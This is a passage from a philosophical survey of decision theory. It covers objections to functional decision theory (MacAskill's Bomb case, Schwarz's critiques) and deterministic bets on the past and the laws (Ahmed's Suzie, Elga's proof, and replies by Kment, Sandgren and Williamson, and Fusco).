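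This is another answer to Nozick, who asked what difference between the two problems could justify different choices. Yudkowsky and Soares support it by imagining that you offer a causalist two binding contracts in advance. She will sign the contract to take one box, if it takes effect before the prediction, because signing makes the million more likely, but she won't sign the contract not to smoke, because that does nothing for her health. So even a causalist has to treat the problems differently when she can bind herself in advance, although she can still say that someone who hasn't signed anything should take both boxes.

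Yudkowsky and Soares, however, recommend that philosophers drop the smoking lesion example, because it requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires. Also, if everyone in her population followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. They prefer an example about blackmail.

You hear a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. Then you get a letter from an honest but greedy predictor, who has found out whether the rumor is true. She writes that she sent the letter because exactly one of these is true: you have no termites and will pay her $1,000, or you have termites and won't pay. Given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that you have no termites, so an evidentialist pays. The tickle defense doesn't give the evidentialist a reason to refuse, because the correlation remains even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

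Suppose that 1 percent of houses have termites. People who would refuse to pay lose $10,000 on average, all of it to termites. People who would pay lose the same amount to termites, plus $1,000 in the other 99 percent of cases, for an average of $10,990. Their willingness to pay means that the letter arrives when there are no termites, but it doesn't keep termites away. Causalists and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay. An evidentialist can protest that everyone who gets the letter and pays turns out to have a sound house, just as nearly everyone who takes one box turns out to have a million dollars. A one-boxer who follows functional decision theory can't use that defense, because she rejects the idea that every such correlation is a reason to act.

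### Deciding early

You may be able to justify one-boxing without abstract computations. Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* that causal decision theorists should take one box because their decision can cause both the prediction and the act.

Spohn thinks the idea is clearer in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks whether you have the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether you drink. You can see in advance that by noon you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to form the intention.

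Spohn separates the decision to drink from the act of drinking. If you leave the decision until noon, you should refuse. But the scientist asked you to decide before midnight, and an early decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The $10,000 outweighs a few bad hours, so you should decide to drink. For Spohn, really deciding includes refusing to reconsider, so you drink when noon comes.

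If you leave the decision out of the graph, its double role appears only as a correlation between drinking and the scanner's reading. Spohn draws this correlation as a "shadow arrow" from the act back to the reading. The arrow looks like backward causation, but it stands for the missing common cause, the decision.

Spohn doesn't think every common cause matters in this way, and he agrees with other causalists about the smoking gene. But he says that if the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, you shouldn't have the desire, and so shouldn't smoke. He regards this as causal decision theory because every arrow in the full graph is an ordinary causal one.

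In Newcomb's problem, you seem to decide in front of the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn suggests that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that you discover this when you deliberate. He compares this with your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before you considered the question. He concedes that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. If you find no such commitment when you see the boxes, making one now can't affect the prediction.

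The difference from functional decision theory matters most for twins. Spohn's common cause is an event in your head that has to come before the prediction and influence it. But your decision doesn't influence your twin in the other room, however early you make it, so his argument gives you no reason to cooperate with her. Yudkowsky's node has no date or location, which lets it connect the twins but also makes it much harder to understand.

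### If the computation gave another answer

Suppose your decision procedure outputs "one box" when you face Newcomb's problem. A fixed computation with fixed inputs can have only one output, so it could not have output "two boxes", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equaled anything other than 7336. But to compare the options, a functional decision theorist has to ask what would have happened if the procedure had output "two boxes".

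Schwarz doubts that this question has a useful answer. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If we suppose in this way that your procedure output "two boxes", it follows that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

Schwarz also argues that the agent's credences would violate the rules of probability. Those rules require anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. But the agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts their consequences. Schwarz therefore rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which gives causal decision theory its formal foundations, also applies to their theory.

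Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. But they point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may well be true, in which case it could not have been false. They add that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to a different output. Their formula avoids the general problem by taking as given a graph of what depends on what.

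The comparison with mathematicians helps only while the agent doesn't know what her procedure will output. Mathematicians can reason about a conjecture because they haven't seen a proof either way. Once the agent knows that her procedure outputs "one box", she knows that it can't output "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares want her to keep using the supposition that it does, even when she is almost certain of her choice. The graph specifies what to calculate in these cases, but it doesn't justify its arrows.

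Schwarz suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who takes two boxes in this problem. This supposition is false if you are a one-boxer, but it isn't impossible, since such agents exist. It works quite naturally for a predictor who studies people before they choose, because she would have found a different kind of agent. It works less well for twins, because if you had been a different kind of agent, your twin might not have been your twin.

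### When do two systems run the same computation?

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) uses the example of a foreign calculator to raise a further problem. The calculator works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours doesn't and omits it where ours does. Perhaps it calculates the answer and then reverses the sign. Or perhaps people in that country use the minus sign for positive numbers, in which case it runs the same computation as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which description is right, and so no fact about whether a predictor's simulation runs the same computation as you.

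A defender could reply that, under either description, if our display had shown a different number, the foreign one would have too. You don't have to settle what your twin's computation is called if you know how her choice varies with yours. But this reply doesn't answer a related objection from MacAskill. On most accounts of computation, a physical system runs many computations at once, because there are many ways to map its states onto the steps of a program. Part of the American economy might happen to match your decision procedure under some mapping. In that case, if your procedure had produced a different output, the economy would have been different too, and you would have to take that into account when choosing a box. A defender needs a principled way to exclude such mappings.

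MacAskill also points out that a predictor can do well without running anything like your computation. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, for example, the predictor could just ask where you are from. Functional decision theory then seems to treat the correlation like the one in the lesion case and recommend two-boxing. The researcher Abram Demski suggested to him that the theory's supporters could accept this. MacAskill replies that they would lose much of their motivation, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. That may be true of evidentialists, but Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on the difference between a predictor and a lesion, so they have more reason to accept Demski's suggestion.

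This view still leaves functional decision theorists with borderline cases. If a gene makes people take one box and also, by a purely physical process, causes a million dollars to be put in it, a functional decision theorist takes both boxes. If instead a person reads the gene, predicts the choice and puts the money in, the theorist presumably takes one box. MacAskill imagines a series of cases in between, with predictors who understand less and less of what they are doing. Somewhere along the series the recommendation has to change, and he finds it hard to believe that a tiny change in the mechanism could matter so much.

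### The bomb in the box

Functional decision theory also differs from both its rivals when you already know what the predictor did. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor put in the million only if she predicted that you would take one box if you saw it. You see the million. Causalists and evidentialists take both boxes, since that gets them an extra $1,000.

A functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000. She asks what would follow from each output her procedure could give on seeing a full box, instead of updating her credences in the usual way when she sees it. If the output were "one box", the million would be there 99 percent of the time. In the other 1 percent she would see an empty box and take the $1,000, for an average of $990,010. If the output were "two boxes", she would see the million only when the predictor made a mistake, for an average of $11,000.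 Drescher also takes one box here.

MacAskill's Bomb case makes this look much worse. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs you $100. Left is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and her note says she predicted Right. You are the only person in the universe, so your choice won't affect how anyone treats you later. Functional decision theory, as MacAskill reads it, tells you to take Left, because if your procedure's output were "Left", there would almost certainly be no bomb. He thinks any plausible theory must tell you to choose the option with the best outcome when you are certain what each option will bring.

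One commenter on the critique argues that you have to look at how people come to be in this situation. If you would take Left even on seeing a bomb, you almost always find no bomb and keep your $100. If you would take Right, you almost always pay. Given the probabilities before the prediction, taking Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Another commenter notes that the story doesn't specify what the simulated you saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, it would have taken Left. A bomb in front of you would then mean the predictor had made a mistake, and even a defender of the theory could take Right. If the simulation did see a bomb, the conflict remains.

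These replies explain why you might want to be someone who takes Left, but they give the person looking at the bomb little reason to take it, because she knows she is in the rare case where that policy is fatal. Schwarz makes the same complaint about someone who can pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. But she is already being blackmailed, so she can no longer avoid it. A LessWrong user called dxu answered that she may be only a hypothetical person in someone's prediction, and that her decision determines whether she is. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

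Schwarz also describes a case where functional decision theory seems to do badly even on average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so it recommends having them. One commenter objected that the story can't be true of every generation, because some first ancestor had no such father. Schwarz answered that he needs only a reliable connection with the father, and that he could see no statistical sense in which people who follow the theory do better here. Another reader, commenting on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, accepted the recommendation and said that a winning agent would have the children.

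MacAskill proposes that we evaluate acts and dispositions separately, both by their causal consequences. It may then be best to be someone who cooperates with her twin, even though defecting is the best act once she is in the room. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) also tries to resolve the impasse, by treating the view as a theory of commitment. This would make it much easier to defend a policy of refusing to pay $100 for the box without the bomb, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold a stronger view. They think that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act in advance, it is also rational to do it when the time comes, whether or not you bound yourself.

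## Bets on the laws of nature and on the past

Drescher imagined a man who raises his hand because he wants the state of the universe a billion years ago to have been one that leads to his raising it. Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is False*, describes a bet based on a similar wish and argues that causal decision theory gives bad advice about it. The bet requires no predictor, because the state of the distant past determines what the agent will do.

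### Suzie's bet

Billy offers Suzie two bets on the proposition P that the past determined her to take Bet 2. She must take one of them, either Bet 1 by raising her hand or Bet 2 by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet, but also that the laws of nature and the distant past together determine which one she will take. By "free", Ahmed means only that a decision theory ought to be able to advise her. More exactly than before, he takes P to be true if the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws, entails that Suzie lowers her hand now.

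She has no influence over that day, so a causalist uses the same credence in P, call it p, for both bets.

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is. It also dominates Bet 2, since it pays more if P is true and costs less if P is false.

But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past didn't determine her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this in advance, so if she is an evidentialist, she takes Bet 2. Nobody in her position ever wins or loses the $10, and a bookie could collect a dollar from her each time she took Bet 1.

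Suzie's case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and two-boxers are used to the objection that they leave with less money. Ahmed thinks Suzie's case is worse for them, for two reasons. First, many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor can't make a mistake, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. Second, it would be rather odd to believe in a perfect predictor, but plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

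The survey was informal, and not everyone agrees with its result. Schwarz's blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws* considers a version in which you simply want a proposition like P to be true and also enjoy raising your hand. Schwarz leans, without much confidence, toward raising it. The proposition looks to him like a prediction that you will lower your hand, and you can't control whether anyone made that prediction.

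Ahmed also describes the bet in a way that makes Bet 1 look worse. A causalist evaluating Bet 1 gives some weight to the possibility that P is true and Suzie takes Bet 1 anyway. If we hold the past fixed, that could happen only if one of Lewis's small miracles broke the actual laws. So among the possibilities the causalist considers, Bet 1 wins $10 if the actual laws fail and loses $1 if they hold, while Bet 2 wins $1 if they hold and loses $10 if they fail. Taking Bet 1 therefore amounts to betting that the laws will fail, when Suzie is certain that they will hold.

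Ahmed compares this to a mistake in sports betting. Suppose an oracle tells you that Federer will win 95 percent of his future matches against Nadal, and that Nadal will win all of those on clay. If their next match is on clay, you should bet on Nadal and ignore the wider statistic. He thinks causalists make the same mistake when they compare how the bets do across a range of merely possible worlds, although Suzie knows how each bet would turn out in the actual world.

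Giving up determinism doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the laws leave room for chance, and a proposition Q about the distant past is true for 20 percent of people who take Bet 1 and 80 percent of people who take Bet 2. Ahmed changes the payoffs so that Bet 1 wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Bet 1 is still better by $2 whether Q is true or false. But people who take Bet 1 lose 20 cents on average, while people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents.

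### Which laws?

In P, "the laws" can mean either the laws of the actual world, even when we are imagining a different one, or the laws of whatever world we are imagining. The choice of reading doesn't affect whether P is actually true, but it does affect whether P would have been true if Suzie had chosen differently.

If P is true and Suzie takes Bet 2, a causalist who holds the past fixed imagines her taking Bet 1 instead, after a small miracle. If "the laws" means the actual laws, P is still true in the imagined world, because the actual laws and that past still entail that she lowers her hand, even though the imagined world doesn't obey those laws. She would therefore have won $10 by taking Bet 1.

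If "the laws" means whatever laws hold in the imagined world, P is false there, because if that world's laws and past entailed that she took Bet 2, she would have taken it. So she would have lost $1.

Gallow uses this distinction against Hedden, who presented the same pair of bets as a problem for causal decision theory. If P is about whatever laws hold, Suzie can't possibly take Bet 1 while P is true. She could then never win the $10 in the table, so Bet 1 doesn't dominate. The dominance argument works only if P is about the actual laws, which is how Ahmed defines P.

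Gallow works out what a causalist who uses Lewis's miracles should do if P is about whatever laws hold. Bet 1 is certain to lose $1. If Suzie is in fact going to take Bet 2, Bet 2 would win $1. If she is in fact going to take Bet 1, taking Bet 2 would require a miracle. The laws of the imagined world wouldn't determine her choice, so P would be false and she would lose $10. Let b be her credence that she will take Bet 2.

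Bet 1: −1

Bet 2: b − 10(1 − b) = 11b − 10

Bet 2 is better only if b is more than 9/11, or about 82 percent, so the advice depends on what she already expects to do, as it did in Death in Damascus. Hedden thinks Bet 2 would win in either case, because the imagined world could have deterministic laws that include an exception for the miracle. Gallow replies that for Lewis only regularities count as laws, and a description of what happened on one occasion isn't a regularity.

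Schwarz shows how easy it is to confuse the two meanings. Suppose someone offers you a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. You can't lose, so it seems you should take it even if it pays very little. But suppose you do take it. If you had bet against the proposition instead, at least your bet would have been different from how it actually is, so you would have won. Causal decision theory then seems to recommend betting against a logical truth.

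The mistake is to read "actually" one way when judging that the bet is safe and another way when imagining the alternative. Schwarz thinks readers may make the same mistake about Suzie. If P means only that something in the past makes her lower her hand, Suzie can make P false by raising it, and a causalist can agree that she should take Bet 2. The bet is a problem for causalists only if P is a fixed fact about prehistory, and then it is less obvious what she should do. Schwarz says we should name a particular system of laws, as Ahmed does in his later book, instead of talking about "the actual laws".

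The recommendation also depends on how the bet is settled. If Billy works out whether P is true by watching Suzie's hand, her winnings depend on her hand and not on prehistory, and causal decision theory again recommends Bet 2. Gallow avoids this by having an omniscient deity pay her in the afterlife. We can also leave out the payment and suppose that the agent simply cares how things were in the past.

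### Elga's two cases

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, uses a specific theory and an agent who cares about the facts themselves. Let D be the proposition that some particular deterministic theory, such as a version of Newtonian mechanics, is true without exception. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. H is only about the state of the world in 1900. It could be true even if D were false, but then it wouldn't settle what you do.

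Elga describes two cases in which you have the same credences but care about different things. In both, you can raise your hand or not, and you are certain that your choice does not causally influence D or H.

In "Betting on the laws", you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You value being right at 1 and being wrong at 0, and you care about nothing else. You think D is more likely true than false. Surely you should endorse D, whatever your views about decision theory.

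In "Newcomb on the past", you no longer care whether you are right about D. The truth of H is worth $1,000,000 to you, and keeping your hand down is worth $1,000.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep it down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the state of the world in 1900 in place of the prediction. Whatever the world was like in 1900, you get $1,000 more if you keep your hand down. Anyone who takes both boxes for this reason seems committed to keeping her hand down here.

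### Holding the past fixed, or the laws

Suppose that your credence in D is 0.9 and that you are equally likely to raise your hand or keep it down. If D is false, H is as likely to be true as false, whatever you do. If D is true, H is true exactly when you raise your hand. Your credences are then:

| | D and H | D, not H | H, not D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | 0.45 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
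| You keep it down | 0 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

To evaluate raising your hand, you move the probability in the bottom row to worlds where you raise it. The difficult part is the 0.45 assigned to worlds where D is true and H is false. If you raised your hand in one of these worlds, either D would be false or H would be true.

If you hold the past fixed and allow a miracle, H stays false, so D becomes false, and D keeps only the 0.45 already in the top row. The same reasoning gives D 0.45 if you keep your hand down, so your denial of D has a 0.55 chance of being right. This assumes that D would still be false in any world where it is already false. The calculation therefore favors denying D, even though you are 90 percent sure of it.

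The calculation leaves the probability of H at 0.5 on either supposition. In the Newcomb case, raising your hand is therefore worth $500,000 and keeping it down is worth $501,000, as a two-boxer would expect.

If you hold the laws fixed instead, the 0.45 goes to worlds where D is still true and H is also true, so the past is different. D keeps its probability of 0.9, and endorsing it is clearly better. But H now has a probability of 0.95 if you raise your hand and 0.05 if you don't, so raising it is the better choice in the Newcomb case, equivalent to taking one box.

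| | Endorse D | Deny D | Raise hand for H | Keep it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past held fixed | 0.45 | 0.55 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Laws held fixed | 0.9 | 0.1 | $950,000 | $51,000 |

Each method gives the answer causalists want in one case and the wrong answer in the other. In this example, conditioning on the act, as an evidentialist does, gives the same figures as holding the laws fixed.

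A higher credence in D doesn't help someone who uses miracles to evaluate counterfactuals. Williamson and Sandgren explain why in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021). In their example, a scientist has to endorse or deny a deterministic theory. If the theory is true and she endorses it, she is right, but she would also have been right if she had denied it, because a miracle would have occurred and the theory would have been false. If the theory is true and she denies it, she is wrong, but for the same reason she would also have been wrong if she had endorsed it.

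If the theory is true, then, she does equally well either way. If it is false to begin with, she does better by denying it. Denying it therefore always has the higher expected value, and the difference equals her credence that the theory is false. If her credence in the theory is 0.9, the difference is 0.1, and if it is 0.999, the difference is 0.001.

In an earlier post, *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines her defending this to a colleague. She would have to say that she believes the theory, but that it would have been false if she had endorsed it, because she was in fact going to deny it. On this defence, she had no choice but to get it wrong. Schwarz remarks that this would hardly satisfy her colleague.

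### Elga's proof

Ahmed had argued against several versions of causal decision theory separately. Elga proves more generally that no theory can give both of the answers causalists want if it calculates an act's expected value using a supposition function. The proof requires only that the function return credences that obey the rules of probability and make you certain that you do the act. It therefore covers Lewis's method of averaging over dependency hypotheses, as well as conditioning and imaging.

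Let the letters below stand for whatever probabilities the function returns.

| | D and H | D, not H | H, not D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | 0 | b | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | f | d | e |

Each row adds up to 1, and the zeros come from the definition of H. If D is true and you raise your hand, the state of the world in 1900 must have been one that leads to your raising it, so H is true. If D is true and you keep your hand down, H must be false.

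1. In "Betting on the laws", you are right to endorse D if it is true, which has probability a. You are right to deny it if it is false, which has probability d + e. If endorsing is to be better, then d + e < a.

2. In "Newcomb on the past", let M be the value of H and T the value of keeping your hand down. Raising your hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. If keeping it down is to be better, then M(a + b) < Md + T.

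3. If we subtract Md from both sides and divide by M, we get a + b − d < T/M.

4. A two-boxer keeps her hand down however small T is compared with M. We can make T/M as close to zero as we like, so a + b − d can't be greater than zero. This means that a ≤ d − b.

5. Steps 1 and 4 together give d + e < a ≤ d − b, and therefore b + e < 0.

6. But b and e are probabilities, so they can't add up to less than zero.

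So no supposition function recommends endorsing D and also recommends keeping your hand down however small T is compared with M.

In step 4, the letters must stand for the same numbers whatever M and T are. They do, because a supposition function depends only on your credences, not on what you care about. If we used only the prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the proof would show only that b + e is less than 0.001. Some supposition functions meet that condition and give both answers, but they would no longer give both if we made the smaller prize small enough.

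Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, points out two other assumptions. The first is that zero probabilities stay at zero when you suppose an act, even if you are asking what would have happened rather than what you would learn. The second is that you start from the same credences in both cases.

If Elga's assumptions hold, a causalist has to give up one of three things: the judgment that you should endorse a theory you believe, the judgment that you should keep your hand down in the Newcomb case however small the gain, or the use of supposition functions. Elga is a causalist himself and wishes he didn't have to give up any of them.

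### Where the clash comes from

Causalists want to compare acts while holding fixed everything the acts don't influence, which seems to include both the distant past and the laws of nature. But if determinism is true, you can't consistently suppose that you act differently while holding both fixed, as in Dorr's example of the extra blink.

In the example, if you suppose that you raise your hand, D can be true only if H is true, so to keep D's probability at 0.9 you must give H a probability of at least 0.9. If you suppose that you keep your hand down, D can be true only if H is false, so to keep D at 0.9 you must give H at most 0.1. You therefore can't also hold the past fixed, which would require giving H the same probability on both suppositions. Elga proves that the same conflict arises whenever your credence in D is above one half.

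In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, Solomon finds the same difficulty in the outcomes. If the past may have determined your choice, some combinations of an act and a state are contradictory, such as keeping your hand down when D and H are both true. Nobody can sensibly assign these combinations a value, but Solomon argues that the reasoning behind two-boxing gives them some probability, which leaves the expected values undefined.

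Holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary creates a similar problem for bets about history. Williamson and Sandgren imagine that the scientist is convinced of determinism and is writing about whether the universe was ever in a certain state. She has excellent evidence that it was. If the past would have been different if she had denied that the universe was ever in that state, her denial might have been true, so she may have no reason to prefer the conclusion her evidence supports. The state would have to be specified in microscopic detail, since on views like Dorr's the large-scale past would have been the same. But Williamson and Sandgren think it is just as irrational to bet against your evidence about the past as against your evidence about the laws.

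Schwarz combines the two bets. In Elga's terms, suppose you have strong evidence for both D and H. You raise your hand to affirm that both are true, and keep it down to deny that both are. It seems you should raise it. But D and H together entail that you raise your hand. So if you suppose that you keep it down, at least one of them must be false, and your denial is certain to be right. If you suppose that you raise it, you aren't certain to be right, because your evidence could be misleading. Every supposition function therefore favors denial, including the evidentialist's.

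## How each side answers the deterministic bets

Elga's proof leaves a causalist three possible replies: she can deny that you should endorse a theory you believe, deny that you should keep your hand down in the case about 1900, or stop relying on a single supposition function. Philosophers have tried all three, and a few deny that the bets are decisions. To compare the replies, suppose as before that your credence in the deterministic theory, D, is 0.9 and that you are equally likely to raise your hand or keep it down. H is the proposition that the world in 1900 was in a state that, given D, leads to your raising your hand.

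### Letting your choice affect the laws

According to Elga, the philosopher Adam Bales has expressed sympathy for the idea that your choice influences which laws hold. The idea fits a Humean view, on which laws are the best summary of everything that ever happens, rather than something that governs events. Raising your hand is one of the events they summarize, so if you had kept it down, a different summary might have been the best.

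If so, the bet on the laws can't arise as described, because you are supposed to be certain that you have no influence over D. The causalist can then keep Lewis's miracles and accept the resulting recommendation to deny D. A milder version of this reply, following Hitchcock, replaces causal influence with counterfactual dependence that doesn't backtrack. On this version, you don't cause the laws, but they would have been different if you had acted differently, and that dependence is enough to favor denying D.

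An unwelcome consequence is that a physicist with excellent evidence for D should publish a denial of it. Her supposed influence over D is also very odd, because D would be false if she did whatever it rules out, but she doesn't know which act that is.

### Raising your hand for 1900

Evidentialists give up the other verdict, which commits them to nothing they hadn't already accepted. They endorse D, and they raise their hands for the same reason that they take one box in Newcomb's problem.

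A causalist can reach the same answers by holding the laws fixed, as Dorr does, and still take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Elga suggests that we can tolerate the causalist's surprising verdict about 1900, because someone who would pay a fortune for the world to have been in one microscopic state rather than another has very eccentric values.

But holding the laws fixed causes trouble with other bets, such as Williamson and Sandgren's bet on history. Kment adds another in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. In it, you are certain of determinism and can bet that the laws, together with the actual state of the world at noon yesterday, entail that you keep your arm down.

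| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

On Dorr's view, if you had acted differently, yesterday would have been slightly different but the laws would have been the same. The bet is about yesterday as it actually was, so the proposition's truth value would not have changed. Raising your arm is therefore better by $9 whether the proposition is true or false. Yet everyone who raises an arm loses $1, and everyone who keeps it down wins $1. Dorr's account of counterfactuals handles this bet no better than Lewis's account, with its miracles, handled Suzie's bet on whether the past determined her to take Bet 2.

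### Leaving out what the laws exclude

Sandgren and Williamson amend Lewis's theory. Their example is Simone, a determinist who can bet on a proposition about the past in which her credence is 0.99. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the proposition is true, it and the laws of nature determine that she won't bet. The usual causal calculation values betting at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, and not betting at $0. By this calculation, she should bet, although she can win only if something breaks the laws of nature.

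They accept that "if I bet, I would win a car" is probably true. They think Simone should ignore it, because hoping to win would be hoping for different laws. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Cross out each combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that would violate the laws.
2. For each act, set aside the hypotheses crossed out for that act, and scale up the credences in the rest so that they add up to 1.
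3. Calculate expected values with the new credences and choose the act with the highest.

For Simone, this excludes the case where she bets and the proposition is true. Betting is then worth −$10, so she refuses. For Suzie, it excludes the $10 win and the $10 loss. Bet 1 is then worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so she takes Bet 2.

These figures are the same as the evidentialist's, so one might ask whether the theory is still causal. Sandgren and Williamson answer that they cross out a combination because the laws forbid it, not because the act is evidence against it. In most decisions they cross out nothing. For example, a determinist choosing whether to carry an umbrella believes that the laws exclude one of her options, but she doesn't know which, so she considers both.

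They don't say how sure you must be that a combination breaks the laws before you cross it out. If you must be certain, a 1 percent doubt about determinism brings back every combination, and Suzie should take Bet 1 after all. You would also keep your hand down in the case about 1900 if your confidence in D were 0.9. If high confidence is enough, a tiny change in confidence will at some point reverse the advice. A third option is to cross out what you know the laws forbid, but then the advice depends on what counts as knowledge. Elga notes that they don't intend the procedure to deal with the bet on the laws by itself.

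Kment has a smoother rule. As Elga roughly states it, you evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with every truth beyond your influence. To evaluate raising your hand, you set aside the 0.45 of your credence on which D is true and H is false, since those facts rule out raising it. That leaves 0.55, of which 0.5 has H true. If nothing settles your act when D is false, the figures are:

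Raise your hand: (0.5 ÷ 0.55) × $1,000,000 ≈ $909,000

Keep it down: (0.05 ÷ 0.55) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 ≈ $92,000

So you raise it. In the bet on the laws, D has a probability of about 0.82 (0.45 ÷ 0.55) whichever act you evaluate, so you endorse it.

Kment describes the theory as a mixture. You should calculate as an evidentialist on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your act, and as a causalist on the assumption that they don't. You then average the two results, with weights that depend on how likely you think each assumption is, which avoids a sudden jump when you become certain of one.

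### Keeping both verdicts

Some replies let you endorse D and also keep your hand down, by giving up something in the proof's idea of supposing an act.

In their paper on law-abiding decision theory, Williamson and Sandgren attribute the problem with the bet on the laws to counterfactuals that make the laws depend too easily on what we do. Dropping a cup can affect whether it breaks, but surely not whether Newtonian physics is true. They adopt a remedy from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. To work out what would have happened if you had acted differently, you consider a world with the same past and laws in which you act differently anyway. If the past and laws rule out that act, the world is an impossible one.

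Impossible worlds can be more or less like ours. A world like this one, except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle, is much closer to ours than a world in which every statement is true. Williamson and Sandgren want the closest world to contain one small impossibility around the time of the act and as few others as possible. Without this limit, the closest world in which a scientist denies D might be one in which she both denies and endorses it, and so is right anyway.

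With the limit, endorsing D would be right exactly when D is true, so endorsing gets 0.9 and denying gets 0.1. The same method, applied to the case about 1900, leaves the probability of H at 0.5 whatever you do, and keeping your hand down is better by $1,000. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assigns zero probability to your keeping your hand down when D and H are both true, and an impossible world can contain that combination.

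But you then need to assign values to contradictory outcomes, and Schwarz, who had tentatively suggested a similar idea in 2014, was unsure how to do that. Impossible worlds also don't help Suzie. If the past determined that she would take Bet 2, that would still be true if she took Bet 1, and Bet 1 would win $10. So she also needs the crossing-out procedure.

The other proposal in the paper avoids impossible worlds by using a rigid name, which refers to the same thing in every possibility we consider. When scientists argue about D, they care whether this world obeys it. Like Ahmed's P, this is a claim about the actual laws, so its truth or falsity would have been the same if a miracle had made you act differently. A bet on that claim therefore wins or loses as the scientist expects, and she should endorse D.

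One difficulty is that in the usual possible-worlds framework, a claim about one named world is true at every world or at none, so its probability should be 1 or 0, but the scientist's credence is neither. Someone could also offer her a bet on D in the ordinary, fragile sense. Williamson and Sandgren say that causalists who reject impossible worlds can deny that this is a coherent decision, because how her winnings depend on her act would itself depend on her act. They doubt that a rational person needs to be able to make such a bet.

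Gallow aims at the same result with counterfactuals on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. McNamara groups these with approaches that use causal models. Intervening on your act in such a model leaves D and H unchanged, and the model needn't describe a complete world. But Dorr's argument about the extra blink implies that anyone who holds both the past and the laws fixed must either allow impossible worlds or give up Closure. Without Closure, you can't freely combine the things that would have been true and draw conclusions from them.

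Elga also points to Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which doesn't use a supposition function. It compares each act with the average value of the available acts in the same state, and weights the differences by your credence in the state given the act. In the bet on the laws, endorsing D scores 0.5 above average if D is true and 0.5 below if it is false.

Endorse: 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4

Deny: 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.4

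In the case about 1900, keeping your hand down is $500 above average whether or not H is true, so this theory gives both verdicts too. It also implies that Suzie should take Bet 1, which is $4.50 above average in both of her columns. Robert Bassett has proposed a counterexample to the theory.

### Laws as predictors

Fusco accepts both verdicts and questions whether they need to come from the same credences. She treats D as a predictor. You are confident that D is true, but you don't know what it predicts about your hand, because you don't know the exact state of the early universe. As you lean towards raising your hand, you become more confident that D predicts you will raise it, and so more confident in H.

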